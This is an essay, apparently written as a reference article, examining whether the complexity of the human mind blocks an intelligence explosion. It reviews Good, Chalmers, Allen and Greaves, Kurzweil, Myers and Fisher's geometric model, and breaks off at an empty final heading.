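# Can intelligence be improved by those who do not fully understand it? The objection to the Singularity from the complexity of the mind

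## The intelligence explosion and the objection from complexity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence grows far beyond human intelligence. The best-known account of how this could happen is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. A related term is recursive self-improvement, in which the improved system carries out the next improvement. The word "singularity" is also used more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", though he described one long exponential curve with no decisive turning point. In what follows, the Singularity means an intelligence explosion that leads far beyond human intelligence.

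Some critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion argue that nobody can deliberately raise the intelligence of a system whose workings they do not understand, and that the human mind is too complex for humans to understand in time, or at all. If they are right, the sequence of ever better designers never begins.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 article that later writers often date to 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

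In the abstract of his article, Good wrote that designing the machine would require people to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected his own theory of the brain to explain its behaviour only in part. He therefore thought the first machine would require more understanding than anyone had in 1965, but much less than a complete theory. Machines would design the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

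The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), quotes Good's passage and breaks the reasoning into three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers allows centuries for this.
- Extension: within decades of that, there will be machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- Amplification: within further decades, there will be machines that exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

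Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a legal ban. A critic who thinks that people lack this ability therefore has to show that one of the premises is false, because lacking the ability is not a defeater.

Chalmers offers two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour approximately. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who have forethought, should be able to produce it faster. Extension depends on an "extendible method", his term for a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to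 create more intelligence. Biological reproduction, the current method, is not extendible, but he thinks machine learning probably would be.

Amplification is Good's argument set out step by step. The first machine that is more intelligent than its maker exceeds it by some amount δ. If that machine and each of its successors can build a machine that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough generations will reach any given level of intelligence. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

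### The objection in steps

The objection from complexity runs as follows.

1. To improve a system deliberately, one must understand how it works.
2. The human mind is too complex for minds like ours to understand.
3. Therefore people cannot deliberately raise intelligence above the human level.
4. A machine at the human level would be about as complex as a human mind, and no better placed to understand itself. Therefore it could not deliberately raise its own intelligence either.

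The idea that we must understand intelligence before we can improve it draws its appeal from ordinary engineering. *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), a study of proposals to enhance human beings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, presents this argument before answering it. Even improving a car takes a fair amount of knowledge about how it works, and the brain is arguably the most complex thing anyone has found. Repair looks easier than enhancement, since a mechanic or a doctor can look for what has broken and restore it. Yet doctors often fail even at repair. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, and an estimate that medical treatment causes 2 to 4 per cent of deaths in the United States. This record gives us some reason to doubt that we can improve the brain.

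The claim about complexity has a modest version and an absolute one. The modest version is that the brain is unusually hard to understand and will remain so for a long time. Stephen Smith, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute in Seattle, doubts that any simple, easily understood machine could account for all of human feeling, history, art and science. Paul Allen, Mark Greaves and the engineer Igor Aleksander hold versions of this view.

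The absolute version of the objection holds that no mind can ever understand itself. According to an old joke, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The physicist Emerson Pugh was telling this joke around 1938, according to his son. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended the same idea seriously in *The Sensory Order* (1952). The blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (Man Without Qualities, 2020) quotes his central claim: "An apparatus of classification cannot explain anything more complex than itself". Hayek regarded this limit as a general case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove.

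If Hayek was right, his principle would support the last step of the objection. A machine more complex than a human brain might explain the human brain, but it could not explain itself, and the same would hold for each of its successors. According to the essay *Hayek's Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, however, Hayek's work puts a complete understanding of the mind's place in nature permanently out of reach, and somebody who wants to improve a memory or a learning procedure may not need a complete understanding. The appeal to Gödel does not show that they do, because his theorem limits what a formal system can prove, not what an engineer can improve by trial.

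The objection's inference from humans to machines also needs more support than it usually gets, because it treats complexity as the only thing that decides whether a system can improve itself. Engineers can copy a program, stop it, alter one part and run the two versions side by side, which nobody can do with a living brain. A human-level machine might understand its own workings as poorly as we understand ours and still be much better placed to experiment on them.

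### Impossible, slow or soon over

Critics who accept the objection draw different conclusions from it, and the evidence that would settle one conclusion would not settle the others.

The strongest conclusion is that deliberate improvement beyond the human level is impossible. Chalmers calls this possibility a "failure of takeoff", in which more intelligent systems could exist but human intelligence is not high enough to create them. This conclusion requires the absolute claim about complexity, because ignorance that may end in fifty years would not make such improvement impossible. One clear case of people deliberately building a system more intelligent than themselves would refute it.

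A more cautious critic says that improvement is possible but slow, because each advance has to wait for hard research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad collects evidence that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and computer chips kept doubling in capacity only because of enormous increases in staff and money. This argument for slow improvement doesn't depend on any claim about the mind. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and doubts only that they would then rapidly surpass it.

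How slow improvement would have to be to count against the Singularity depends on whose account is being tested. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models it takes less than eighteen months. A critic who established the twenty-year figure would refute that model but not Chalmers's argument, whose premises allow decades for each stage after the first.

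Another view is that improvement begins but soon runs out. Suppose the first generation gains 10 per cent in intelligence and each later gain is half the size of the one before. However many generations follow, the total will never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. With a steady gain of 10 per cent, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers's argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, so shrinking gains do not make it invalid. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether the minimum gain will always be available, and Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He adds that a modest rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would still have some of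 the effects of an explosion.

### What counts as understanding

The objection is that improving intelligence requires understanding it, and that people cannot understand it. This works only if "understand" means the same thing in both claims.

A clockmaker has full mechanistic understanding of a pendulum clock. She knows which parts produce its behaviour and how, so she can predict that a longer pendulum will make the clock run slow and explain why. A driver who fits winter tyres for icy roads has partial understanding. He knows that grip depends on the tyres but may not know how the gearbox works. A home baker who has noticed over the years that dough left overnight in the fridge makes better bread has statistical knowledge. She knows which change goes with a better result, but not why.

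All three can improve something on purpose. The claim that improvement requires understanding is therefore false as a general rule if "understand" means what the clockmaker has. The claim is far more plausible if the word means what the baker has, but then it is hard to see why the complexity of the mind should put such knowledge out of reach, and Hayek's principle, at least, does not rule out noticing what works.

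The critics reasonably reply that intelligence is harder to judge than bread. A baker can taste the result the same day, but anyone who tries to raise intelligence has to rely on a proxy measure, a score that stands in for it, and a change may raise the score without raising intelligence. Statistical knowledge can also mislead on a large scale. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that health authorities have promoted diets and drugs, often on the basis of large clinical trials, and later found that they did harm. On this view, anyone trying to improve a mind needs at least some understanding of how it works to avoid being misled by results.

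Bostrom and Sandberg recommend a kind of partial understanding that has little to do with mechanism. They ask why, if a proposed change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved it. Sometimes there is a good answer. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, people may want something other than reproductive success, or they may have tools that evolution lacked. For example, the brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce but is a small one for most people in rich countries today. That gives some reason to think that a brain that used more energy could be better now. Seeing this reason does not require a theory of how the brain thinks, but it also does not identify which drug or gene would produce the improvement.

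### Four tasks

How much an improver needs to understand also depends on the task. The debate tends to conflate four tasks that may require quite different levels of understanding.

Producing intelligence may require very little understanding of it. Parents produce intelligent children without knowing any neuroscience. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines can outperform people at a task long before anyone understands how they do it. He was worried about control, since criticizing a machine after it has acted is of little use, but his point also counts against the idea that a machine can't perform well until someone understands how it works.

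A method that can produce intelligence may not be able to raise it even once. Chalmers gives the example of reproduction, which produces intelligent children, though having better sex does not make them more intelligent. Brain emulation, even if perfected, would have the same limitation, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent.

An intelligence explosion requires repeated improvements in intelligence, so the objection has more force against it than against a single improvement. A lucky discovery can produce one gain, but a trick that worked on one system may fail on its successor, which is new and perhaps more complicated to understand.

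The hardest part of raising intelligence may be avoiding damage to something else. Caffeine and the drug modafinil let people stay awake longer, but sleep has functions besides saving energy, and scientists understand them poorly, so Bostrom and Sandberg warn that cutting sleep may do hidden harm. Chalmers's premises do not cover this kind of damage, but it is relevant to them because a system that became better at most things but worse at designing its successor would end the sequence.

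For each of the following cases, from natural selection to programs that rewrite programs, the questions are which of these four tasks was accomplished and how much anyone understood at the time.

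## Must a theory of the mind come first? Allen, Aleksander and the replies

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted the Singularity for about 2045. Kurzweil based the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which says that information technologies improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but they thought it was very far off because nobody could write the necessary software without first understanding the mind.

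### Three routes to the software

Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because running today's software faster does not make it more intelligent. Somebody has to write better software, and AI Impacts' outline of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, lists three ways to get it. Scientists could work out how the brain produces thought and write programs on the same principles, scan a brain and reproduce it in a computer, or build something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

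Allen and Greaves thought that scientists were very unlikely to understand the brain by 2045. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces the passage in which they call for "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" and add that researchers have barely begun to gain it. Neuroscience would have to advance far faster to get there in time, and they saw no sign of this. Its big discoveries have come at irregular intervals. Their examples include long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons, and neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself.

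Allen and Greaves argued that duplicating a brain, unlike photocopying a page, would require understanding it, because a scan shows where the parts are but not what they do. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a programmer who has a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy but could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together.

They judged that AI research in 2011 was nowhere near building intelligence from scratch and was not improving exponentially. They expected AI research to slow down for the same reason as brain research.

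Some of these claims are better supported than others. The point about duplication gives a specific reason why a scan is not enough. The claims about the speed of research are much harder to assess, and AI Impacts concludes that the article does not offer enough evidence to settle them. We cannot tell whether researchers will succeed by a particular date just from knowing that progress is slow and that there is far to go. We would need comparable measures of how much brain science and AI have achieved, and how fast.

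The argument also has an internal tension. If building from scratch is a separate route, then a theory of human cognition is one way to get the software, not a precondition for it. Allen and Greaves need the further claim that building from scratch requires such a theory too. They assert this in a passage reproduced in the notes *Existential risk from AI*, where they write that people cannot create the software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. Their opponents deny this claim, and engineers have since built capable language models by training large neural networks without such a theory.

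### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves called their main reason for expecting no acceleration the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and must extend their theories in ever more complicated ways. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them applying this to neuroscience, where they argue that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so the task grows as they learn.

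*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on the NESS's neurology blog, had described much the same effect a year earlier. It contrasts understanding the brain with sequencing the human genome. The last tenth of the genome was about as hard to sequence as the first, so the project sped up as the machines improved and finished ahead of schedule. In brain research, each advance uncovers a further level of complexity. The post illustrates this with an imaginary technology in which each 1 per cent improvement is ten times as hard as the one before.

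Suppose that research tools double in power every two years. If each step is ten times as hard as the last, finishing it in the same time requires tools ten times as powerful, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years. Each further 1 per cent would therefore arrive about 6.6 years after the previous one, and the final 10 per cent would take about 66 years. If each step were only twice as hard as the last, a new one would arrive every two years. Progress is steady in both cases because the problems get harder exponentially as the tools improve exponentially. This prevents acceleration, which is what Allen and Greaves needed against Kurzweil, but it does not make understanding impossible. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, which they did not measure.

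It is also unclear that slower progress in understanding intelligence would mean slower progress in performance. The NESS gave speech recognition as an example of a technology with diminishing returns, which was reasonable in 2010. Within a few years, engineers had made speech recognition far more accurate by training neural networks on large collections of recordings, without first working out how people understand speech.

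Allen and Greaves described the brake as a feature of natural systems, which scientists must study as they are. Someone who builds a system from scratch can choose a simpler design. Large computer programs do become harder to change as they grow, so engineering may face a similar brake, but the history of neuroscience is not evidence for it.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied about a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title the article had borrowed. Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such trends "work until they don't". Kurzweil defended his forecasts by comparing the law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas particle, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the gas as a whole very precisely.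 Similarly, he argued, nobody can predict which research project will succeed, but the price and capacity of computing follow a smooth curve. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to another technology and the curve continued.

This is a fair defence of forecasts about hardware, but a weaker one of forecasts about understanding, because physicists can measure the pressure of a gas and nobody can similarly measure how well we understand the brain. The biologist PZ Myers (2010) had already objected, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much scientists know now, how much they need to know or how quickly they are learning it. Without a starting value, the claim that knowledge grows exponentially does not yield a date.

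Kurzweil also replied that the brain is simpler than Allen and Greaves supposed. They had written that every neural structure is unique. He answered that this was impossible because the genome, which contains the design of the brain, is too small to describe so many unique structures.

### How much information is in the design of a brain?

Kurzweil had made this argument at a conference in 2010. Myers quotes a press report of his calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*:

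- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits.
- There are 8 bits in a byte, so this comes to 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million.
- Much of the genome is repetitive. Removing the repetition leaves about 50 million bytes.
- Kurzweil assigns half of this to the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line.

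His figures vary. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* he puts the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, and elsewhere he has given a range of 30 to 100 million. This makes little difference to the argument because listing the brain's connections would take far more information. Kurzweil counts about 100 trillion connections. With roughly 100 billion neurons to choose from, recording where one connection leads takes about 37 bits, or between four and five bytes. A list of all the connections would therefore take more than 400 trillion bytes, at least 16 million times Kurzweil's 25 million.

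The genome cannot contain such a list. Kurzweil concludes that the genome specifies self-organising processes that start from random arrangements, and that the brain's design is highly repetitive. In the cerebellum, for example, a module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times.

Myers objected that a genome contains instructions for making proteins and rules about when cells should make them, not a description of a brain. The brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. In Kurzweil's calculation it would count for about 12 bytes, but biologists could not work out its function from those bytes. They had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others to find that RHEB acts on two larger groups of proteins and helps control how cells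 multiply.

In his later post, Myers compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems, computer games and Microsoft Word must contain very little information. The NESS adds that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop, and the language areas need exposure to language.

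Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding. Kurzweil was trying to put an upper limit on how complicated the brain's design could be, not proposing to reconstruct a brain from its genome. But Myers's objection also affects the limit, because the length of a description depends on what its reader already has. A trained cook can follow the instruction "Make a béchamel", while a beginner needs half a page. The genome is read by a living cell, which relies on the body around it and on chemistry. A programmer using Kurzweil's 25 million bytes would have to supply a substitute for all of this, and his calculation does not include what that would require.

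Even so, Myers's criticism does not show that anyone must specify 100 trillion connections one by one, since nature doesn't. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* also reproduces Kurzweil's answer to the point about experience, which is that AI systems can learn too. If most of the detail in an adult brain comes from development and learning, a designer may only need to supply a starting structure and a good way of learning.

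Even a design this short could be hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, and the number of different programs of that length has about 60 million digits. The design could also be hard to understand. The rules of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, fit into a few lines, but mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can tell whether one pattern will ever lead to another. Kurzweil's calculation gives a reason to think that the design of a mind may be short, which is compatible with Allen and Greaves's claim that it is hard to understand.

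Kurzweil did not deny that some understanding was necessary. He wanted researchers to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use what they learned to design AI. His most damaging remark, made in passing, was that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. If so, the amount of information in the genome hardly matters to the debate.

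Other defenders of the Singularity rejected the demand for understanding outright. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and model systems they do not understand, so a sufficiently detailed model of a brain would think even if nobody could explain how. He expected scanners to capture the brain's activity as well as its structure. His example, functional magnetic resonance imaging, is a poor one because it tracks changes in blood flow across regions that contain many thousands of neurons and cannot show what any single neuron is doing. But he was right to distinguish two kinds of knowledge that Allen and Greaves had treated as one. Someone who copies a brain needs to know how neurons behave, but not how their behaviour adds up to thinking.

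### Complete self-knowledge

Allen and Greaves were mainly concerned with reaching human-level intelligence. The engineer Igor Aleksander made a stronger claim about going beyond it in *Design and the Singularity* (2012), one of 26 responses that appeared after Chalmers invited replies to his 2010 article. According to Chalmers's summary, Aleksander held that designing a system with more than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. The writer Ted Chiang published a version of the objection from complexity in *The New Yorker* in 2021.

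Chalmers answered that it was far from clear why self-knowledge had to be complete. His first counterexample was brain emulation, in which engineers might reproduce a brain by brute force, with little theory of how it works, and develop the theory afterwards by experimenting on the copy. He also pointed out that artificial evolution and machine learning might produce intelligence very different from ours, in which case even complete self-knowledge would be of limited use.

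The reply about emulation is weaker than it looks, because an emulation would match human intelligence, and Aleksander was talking about exceeding it. Somebody would still have to find out what to change in the emulation to make it more intelligent. The suggestion that the theory could come later leaves open the possibility that exceeding human intelligence does require one. Emulation would still give researchers a much better way to study the mind, because they could experiment on an emulated brain as freely as on any other program. They might find improvements well before they had a complete psychology.

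Machine learning is a better counterexample because it can go past the human level without first copying the human mind. To rule it out, Aleksander would need to explain why a designer has to understand her own mind to build a different one. An engineer can design a crane without knowing how her arm works. Using an ability doesn't require a theory of it, so intelligence isn't a special case just because the designer uses it to design. People reasoned for thousands of years before anyone studied the psychology of reasoning.

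Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, raised a more modest difficulty in another commentary, *The Singularity Wager* (2012). He suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon, and that artificial evolution might be impossible in the time available if the evolution of intelligence depended on great complexity. Chalmers lists him among the seven commentators who were thoroughly sceptical of the Singularity, and as one of the three in that group who engaged with the argument in detail.

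Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for this reason. He thinks it more than likely that by 2100 researchers will be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how they change. He allows another century for whatever else matters in the structure of neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. That takes us to about 2300. He admits these are "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He was less confident about evolution, and decided to give that argument a secondary role.

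Chalmers's timetable of three centuries makes his position compatible with most of what Allen and Greaves said. They denied that the Singularity would come by 2045, and his position doesn't depend on that date. But a strong enough complexity brake would be a problem for him too. At 6.6 years for each 1 per cent, a complete understanding of the brain would take about 660 years. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a long timetable doesn't answer Plotnitsky unless we also know something about how fast the difficulty grows. Chalmers's better defence is that emulation does not require a complete understanding.

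### Could a brain understand itself?

All of these critics thought that understanding the mind would be slow or difficult, but Pugh's joke about the brain implies that it is impossible. The joke is persuasive because we tend to picture understanding as containment, and a box cannot hold itself or another box of the same size.

Some systems can contain a complete description of themselves. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own complete text, and a theorem in computer science, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that programs can obtain and use their own descriptions. The self-printing program stores part of its text once and uses it twice, first as instructions and then as data. Such a program doesn't understand anything, so it refutes the joke's implicit comparison with boxes but not the suspicion that human beings will never understand their brains.

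People can also understand something too big to hold in mind by compressing it into a few principles. A botanist, for example, can understand how oak trees grow without remembering every leaf. If Kurzweil is right about the brain's repetitive structure, compression should help a great deal in neuroscience too. Myers accepts that the cortex consists of similar elements repeated many times, but says that each pyramidal neuron, a common cell type there, is unique and that the differences matter. According to The NESS, scientists have made most progress with areas such as the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view. Areas that handle abstract thought have no such simple layout. Compression depends on regularity, and we don't yet know how much of it there is in the parts of the brain that matter most for intelligence.

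Instruments also help. A person with paper can do sums she couldn't do in her head, and a computer can keep track of millions of neurons at once. But a scientist might be able to predict what a brain will do by running a computer model, without understanding the brain any better. She would then have useful statistical knowledge but not the understanding that Pugh's joke is about.

The joke is also about one brain trying to understand itself, whereas science is the work of many. Perhaps no single person understands every component of an airliner, but airliners fly safely because thousands of specialists each understand a part. Allen and Greaves could accept this but reply that the complexity brake makes the division of labour take more effort over time, as each specialist knows more about less. Somebody also has to put the parts together, and their comparison with a bird was meant to show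 that this is the hard part. Their worry about effort and delay is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think that a large enough group of people, with good enough instruments, would reach a point they could never pass.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, seems to give the objection mathematical support. Its result comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. If controlling a system well requires a model of it, then improving a mind may seem to require a model of the mind.

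The theorem is about a regulator that responds to the state of a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become less predictable.

Suppose a gardener looks after a greenhouse where half of the nights are cold. On a cold night the greenhouse will be at 20 degrees with the heater on and 8 degrees with it off. On a mild night it will be at 20 degrees with the heater off. If she leaves the heater off on mild nights but forgets to turn it on for one cold night in ten, the temperature is 20 degrees on 95 per cent of nights and 8 degrees on the other 5 per cent, and its entropy is about 0.29 bits. If she always turns the heater on when it is cold, the entropy falls to zero.

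The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, and the responses lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by switching to the response whose outcome is already more common. If the responses lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the state of the system determines what the regulator does.

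This kind of model can contain very little. The gardener's consists of two rules, "cold, heater on" and "mild, heater off", and she could follow them without knowing anything about heat. In the terms used earlier, she needs only what the baker has. The theorem also leaves open how the regulator got its rules. The gardener might have worked them out from physics, copied them from a neighbour or found them by trial and error. Finally, the theorem is about keeping things steady, which is different from improving them. A greenhouse that was always at 8 degrees would also have an entropy of zero, but it would not be a better greenhouse. So the theorem does not show that anyone who raises the intelligence of a system must understand how the system works.

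### Explaining intelligence and producing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, partly agree with both sides. They hold that intelligence can be understood in principle, but that people can produce it before they understand it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the training process that adjusts the numbers inside a system, but not how those numbers produce intelligent behaviour.

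On this view, Allen and Greaves could be right that a theory of the mind is a long way off but wrong to conclude that machines of human intelligence must be equally far away. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Wiener, worry that engineers who cannot explain how a system works will find it hard to make sure it does what they intended. They think this lack of understanding makes an intelligence explosion more dangerous but not much less likely.

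## How natural selection produced intelligence without understanding

Intelligence can arise without anyone understanding how it works, as it did when natural selection produced the human brain. Genes change at random from one generation to the next, and changes that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common. Over hundreds of millions of years, this process turned small wormlike animals into animals that do mathematics.

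Selection also raised intelligence repeatedly, since many of our ancestors were more intelligent than their own ancestors. Each time, it started from the brains that already existed. It also limited the damage from harmful changes, though crudely, because animals with those changes died young or left few offspring.

A critic can point out that natural selection is not deliberate, while the objection from complexity is about deliberate improvement. But people can also use selection deliberately. Farmers bred heavier cattle and sweeter fruit for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They chose which animals and plants would reproduce and looked at the results, so they had the same kind of statistical knowledge as the baker.

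A better reply for the critic is that a process without understanding might take hundreds of millions of years to produce intelligence, or might produce it on only one planet in a trillion. People who want to improve intelligence don't have that much time or that many attempts.

### Repeating evolution on a computer

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argue from human evolution. Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and human beings show the same about intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument can take two forms.

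One form of the argument from evolution is about how hard it is to produce intelligence. If a blind process could do it, it cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably do it too, by whatever method suits them. This assumes that engineers are good at solving such problems, which needs a separate argument. A critic who thinks the mind is too complex for engineers to understand will not grant the assumption.

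The other form of the argument relies on evolutionary algorithms, programs that make many randomly altered copies of a candidate solution, test them, keep the best and repeat. Engineers could use such a program to produce intelligence as natural selection did, without understanding how the result works. This avoids the objection that people must understand intelligence to improve it, but it requires a great deal of computing power.

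Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They assume that 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time and that each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. Other animals bring the total to about 10²⁵. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than real time. A very detailed simulation of one neuron takes about 10¹⁰ calculations for each simulated second, so the computer would need to perform 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. With much simpler models of the neuron, their estimate falls to 10³¹.

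The fastest computer when they wrote reached 10¹⁶. They assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate reaching even the lower figure would take about a century. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸, but they still fall short of that figure by a factor of 10¹³.

These figures may be far too high, because most of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Much of it shaped parasites and the immune systems that fight them. A more intelligent animal may also need more food or take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment it may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Lethal mutations also keep recurring in nature, whereas a programmer could rule them out after the first few. She could also set a series of steadily harder intelligence tests, which no natural environment provides.

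Shulman and Bostrom say such savings might amount to 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. If they amount to 25, an ordinary laptop could meet the lower estimate. If they amount to 5, the higher estimate is still 10³⁹, which is infeasible. They doubt that the savings are large enough for the argument to succeed. So we know that selection can produce intelligence without understanding, but we don't know that people could repeat the process in a reasonable time.

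### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher devised a model that makes the worry about complexity precise by giving the chance that a random change to a complicated system will improve it.

In Fisher's model, an organism is like a recording studio's mixing desk with n sliders, one for each trait. One combination of slider settings gives the best sound, as one combination of traits gives the highest fitness. The organism is a distance z from that best combination, and its fitness depends only on z. A mutation is like a knock to the desk that moves every slider a little in a random direction, and the overall size of the movement is r.

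Part of any random movement is towards or away from the best setting, and the rest is sideways. Sideways movement always increases the distance, just as a walker who sets off at a right angle to the road home ends up further from home. A movement of size r therefore helps only if the part of it that points towards the best setting is larger than r²/2z. In a random movement of n sliders, the typical size of this part is r/√n, so more sliders mean that more of the movement goes sideways. Dividing the amount needed by the typical amount gives r√n/2z, and the chance that the change helps is

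1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. According to Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher’s Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, the approximation holds when n is above about 10.

The table shows the chance for several cases. The last column, calculated from the same geometry, shows the average share of the remaining distance that a helpful change removes.

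| Traits affected (n) | Size of change (r) | Chance that it helps | Distance removed by a helpful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2z | 38% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.2z | 16% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.2z | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.02z | 38% | 0.04% |

With ten traits, more than a third of the changes help, but with a thousand, only about one in 1,300 does. Making the changes ten times smaller brings the share that help back up to 38 per cent, but each helpful change then achieves only about a hundredth as much as it did with ten traits. In this model, complexity makes blind improvement very slow but doesn't stop it.

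Small steps have a further disadvantage in nature. The geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that most small helpful mutations disappear by chance, because their carriers have hardly more offspring than others. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation. A programmer can save every improvement she detects, however small. But if her test results vary by chance, detecting a gain a hundred times smaller takes about ten thousand times as many tests.

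Improvement also gets harder as it proceeds. In the case with a hundred traits, 16 per cent of changes help at first, but once the system is halfway to the optimum, only 2.3 per cent of changes of the same size do. Tenaillon describes experiments with viruses that infect bacteria in which up to 20 per cent of mutations were beneficial in very unfit strains, but researchers detected no beneficial mutations in very fit ones.

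It is hard to say what this implies for intelligence, because nobody knows how far the human brain is from the best possible design for thinking, or whether a single best design exists. If the brain is very far from it, even fairly big random changes might often help.

The effect of complexity on adaptation also depends on whether the best design stays the same. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* compares a fixed optimum with one that moves, as it would if the environment kept changing. More complex organisms adapt in smaller steps when the optimum is fixed, but in larger steps when it moves. Helpful mutations are rarer in complex organisms, so the optimum moves further away before one occurs. The steps are larger because the organisms have fallen further behind, so they do not show that complexity speeds up adaptation.

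### The cost of complexity

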